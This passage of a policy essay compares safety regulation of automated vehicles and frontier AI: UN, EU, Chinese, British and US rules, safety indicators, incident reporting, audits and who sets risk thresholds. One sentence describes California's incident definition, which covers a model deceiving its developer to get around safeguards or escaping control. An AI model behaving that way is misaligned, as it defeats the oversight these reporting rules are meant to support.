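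The authority also receives field data. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft includes three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The periodic reports matter most for SPIs. An authority that received only crash reports would not find out if a fleet's fallback manoeuvres started to fail more often without causing a crash.

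The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer's documents to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable safety risks. It also suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may argue for a different measure. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km. A fleet would have to drive about 900 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the suggested limit, so the authority still has to rely on leading indicators.

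China announced its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles in August 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), the driving system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. China's representative had told a UN meeting that the Chinese rules build on the UN draft but are more detailed.

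Detail can make a requirement easier to test. Under one of the Chinese requirements, a level 3 car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. A tester can check this by ignoring the request, whereas there is no comparably simple test of whether a car drives as well as an attentive person.

The United States may go further in this direction. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior approval. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported that NHTSA planned to seek comments on a set of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles meet the requirements. The agency hopes to finish this work before President Trump's term ends.

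This is almost the opposite of UL 4600, because the regulator would set the pass mark and the manufacturer would not have to make an argument. It would work well for a known problem such as stopping for school buses. But fixed tests cannot cover hazards nobody has thought of, and developers can tune their software to tests they know in advance. A vehicle that passed would still need a safety case and field data.

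American companies already have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but Consumer Reports argues that crash counts mean little without the distance driven. Because they lacked mileage for other companies, the insurance researchers could compare only Waymo with human drivers. Consumer Reports also wants each report to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether it had tried to reach a safe stop, and whether a remote assistant was involved. With that information and the mileage, NHTSA could calculate several SPIs without relying on the company's own figures.

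The people with the best data do not always have the power to act on it. Austin's school district had recordings of Waymo's cars passing its buses, but Waymo refused the district's demand to keep the cars off the road at school times. California, by contrast, was able to ban the company from state freeways. Consumer Reports wants federal rules to leave such powers with states and cities. In its 2024 survey, 52% of American adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles may operate there, and 21% did not.

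### Dividing the work in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a role at each stage. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes one process for checking that a vehicle meets technical standards and another for deciding whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. A regulator then monitors safety data and enforces the rules, and a separate function investigates incidents. The transport secretary must also assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year.

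The draft principles in the consultation would again require vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government proposes to judge this mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined a measurable one. The same objection applies to its chosen standard, since participants in government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous.

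The draft would also require a vehicle to stay within the geographical and technical limits of its authorisation. The ODD would then be a condition that the government had agreed to, and leaving it could breach the authorisation as well as create a problem for the developer's safety case.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) proposed a more detailed division of roles. They wrote the proposal for the British transport department, and it is not law. The vehicle's operator would collect the data and the manufacturer would calculate the SPIs. The regulator would develop the safety targets and thresholds, compare the results with human driving and with the fleet's own past, and impose new requirements if necessary.

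They also consider letting manufacturers set the thresholds. A manufacturer can fit them closely to its own vehicle and ODD, but then nobody can compare one company with another. Suppose one company counts passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian and reports 1 in 10,000, while another counts passes within half a metre and reports 1 in 50,000. The second figure looks better, but the second company's taxis might pass within 1 metre far more often than the first company's.

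Common thresholds would solve this problem, but the regulator would have to group similar services, and small differences between their ODDs can greatly change the risk. A limit that suits wide suburban roads could be impossible to meet in a medieval town centre. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with the manufacturers' thresholds and replacing them with common ones as the regulator learns how conditions affect risk.

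That transition would be easier if each company gave the regulator the distance of every pass within 2 metres, along with the total number of passes. The regulator could later apply any lower threshold, including to old data.

A regulator with data from several fleets could also find out sooner which leading indicators are useful. In one of Perren and colleagues' examples, 10% of the events a measure flags are collisions, 60% are situations with a clear risk, and 30% are false alarms. The measure therefore finds seven times as many relevant events as a count of collisions would. If all the events that weren't collisions were false alarms, it would find no more than the collision count.

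Under the proposed scheme, each manufacturer would see how its own vehicles compare with the safety targets, but the public would see only combined figures for all companies. This would protect commercial information, but a city choosing between two robotaxi companies could not tell from those figures which is safer.

### Laws for general AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

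Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The definition is narrow enough that a developer would generally not have to report a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, even if the user ends up in hospital.

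The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby, has the opposite complaint about the UN draft. The draft requires a report when an injury needs medical attention, and the Alliance fears that this could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. A broad definition does less damage than a narrow one, because analysts can remove trivial events afterwards, as the insurance researchers did, but cannot add events that nobody reported.

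New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state will get warnings sooner, but it still cannot tell how common the problem is without knowing the number of tasks.

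Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass a company that had set itself an easy threshold. UL 4600 had a similar weakness until its second edition required assessors to examine the substance of the safety case.

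The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a stronger power than the fines in the Californian law. However, a recall has little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

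The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to UL 4600. Companies that sign it define in advance the levels of risk and the criteria for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, and they keep monitoring the model after release. They write the criteria themselves but must send them to the EU's AI Office.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). This voluntary commitment goes further than UL 4600, which accepts an assessor from inside the company. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

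None of these AI rules requires an operating domain in UL 4600's sense. California requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and the EU requires similar documentation. Neither requires developers to show that they can detect use outside those limits or that such use is acceptably safe. The UN rules for vehicles cover both.

Thresholds fixed in advance are more common. California's law and the EU's code both call for them, but the developer chooses the values. The figures in the laws, such as $500 million in revenue or 10²⁵ operations, determine which companies or models a law covers, not how much risk is acceptable.

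The largest gap is routine field data. No rule described here requires AI developers to report regularly how often their models misbehave in use, together with the number of tasks or conversations. California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months, but these summarise the company's own judgments.

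| Rules | Who sets acceptable risk | Who assesses the argument | Who outside the company receives field data | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Developer | Independent assessor, who may be an employee | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Developer |
| UN approval regulation | The regulation sets a general level, and the manufacturer explains how to apply it | Approval authority | Approval authority, through incident and periodic reports | Approval authority |
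| British vehicle law | Government | Government | Regulator | Government and regulator |
| US federal vehicle law | NHTSA, through standards and findings of unreasonable risk | Manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | NHTSA, through crash reports | NHTSA, through its powers over defects, and some states |
| State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developer | Developer, with an independent auditor in Illinois from 2028 | State, through incident reports | Mainly the developer, which the state can fine |
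| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Provider, under the Commission's supervision | Provider, and the Commission if it chooses | AI Office, through incident reports | European Commission |

### Should developers set their own limits?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues for flexibility because there is no agreed way to measure a competent and careful driver, so a number written into law now might be wrong. It quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". It also argues that detailed documentation rules could slow down updates that make vehicles safer, and it doubts that any government has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft intends.

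The Alliance also objects to absolute requirements, such as the draft's rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It considers this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. Under such a rule, a single collision caused by the system would be a breach, however safe the fleet was overall.

These arguments apply even more strongly to general AI. Models change within months, so a legal limit tied to one benchmark could be out of date before it took effect. Developers also know far more than regulators about how their models work and which tests are informative.

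The argument against letting developers set their own thresholds is that a company gains from an early release, while much of the risk falls on other people. Suppose that a month before launch, a company's taxis have twice as many close passes as the safety case allows. Fixing the software might take six months, but a manager can double the threshold in an afternoon. If the safety case is private, nobody outside the company will know. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case becomes a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the vehicle is safe enough.

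A company may also choose only the easiest measure to pass, such as a comparison with average human drivers. Besides limiting risk transfer, Koopman and Widen would require vehicles not to drive negligently and to conform to the industry's own safety standards.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports both want objective criteria, and both consider a comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient. The Alliance accepts that regulators should define the safety objectives, provided that manufacturers can choose how to meet them. The two disagree mainly about timing. The Alliance wants regulators to review documents and concentrate on monitoring after release, arguing that earlier checks would delay vehicles that could save lives. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment of the safety claims, so that the public does not have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

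Who should set a threshold may depend on what kind it is. Perren and colleagues report that Britain's Law Commissions consider the acceptable level of remaining risk to be essentially a political decision. Limits on injuries, or on danger to children near school buses, are decisions of this kind, so a public body should set them. The developer is better placed to decide how often a camera may miss a pedestrian, because that is an engineering question that depends on the vehicle's other sensors.

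The developer could then file its engineering thresholds with the regulator before release and explain any later change. This would also ease the shortage of expertise, because almost anyone can notice that a limit has doubled and ask why, while it takes specialists to judge whether a neural network recognises pedestrians well enough.

The political part of setting thresholds is harder for general AI because most of its tasks have no benchmark like the careful driver. A regulator might compare a chatbot's medical advice with doctors' advice, but it has no similar benchmark for an agent that runs thousands of tasks at once. Developers can file thresholds in advance without such a benchmark, so AI regulators could require that first.

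Confidentiality remains a serious objection to disclosure. A safety case reveals how a product works, and the Alliance also fears that lawyers will use internal safety analyses against the companies that wrote them. An engineer who expects to be quoted in court may leave out a doubt that an assessor needs to see. The Alliance suggests confidentiality agreements for reviewers and redacted versions for the public, which would protect designs and source code. But confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the thresholds and SPI results, because they reveal much less about how the product works and the public needs them to judge its safety.
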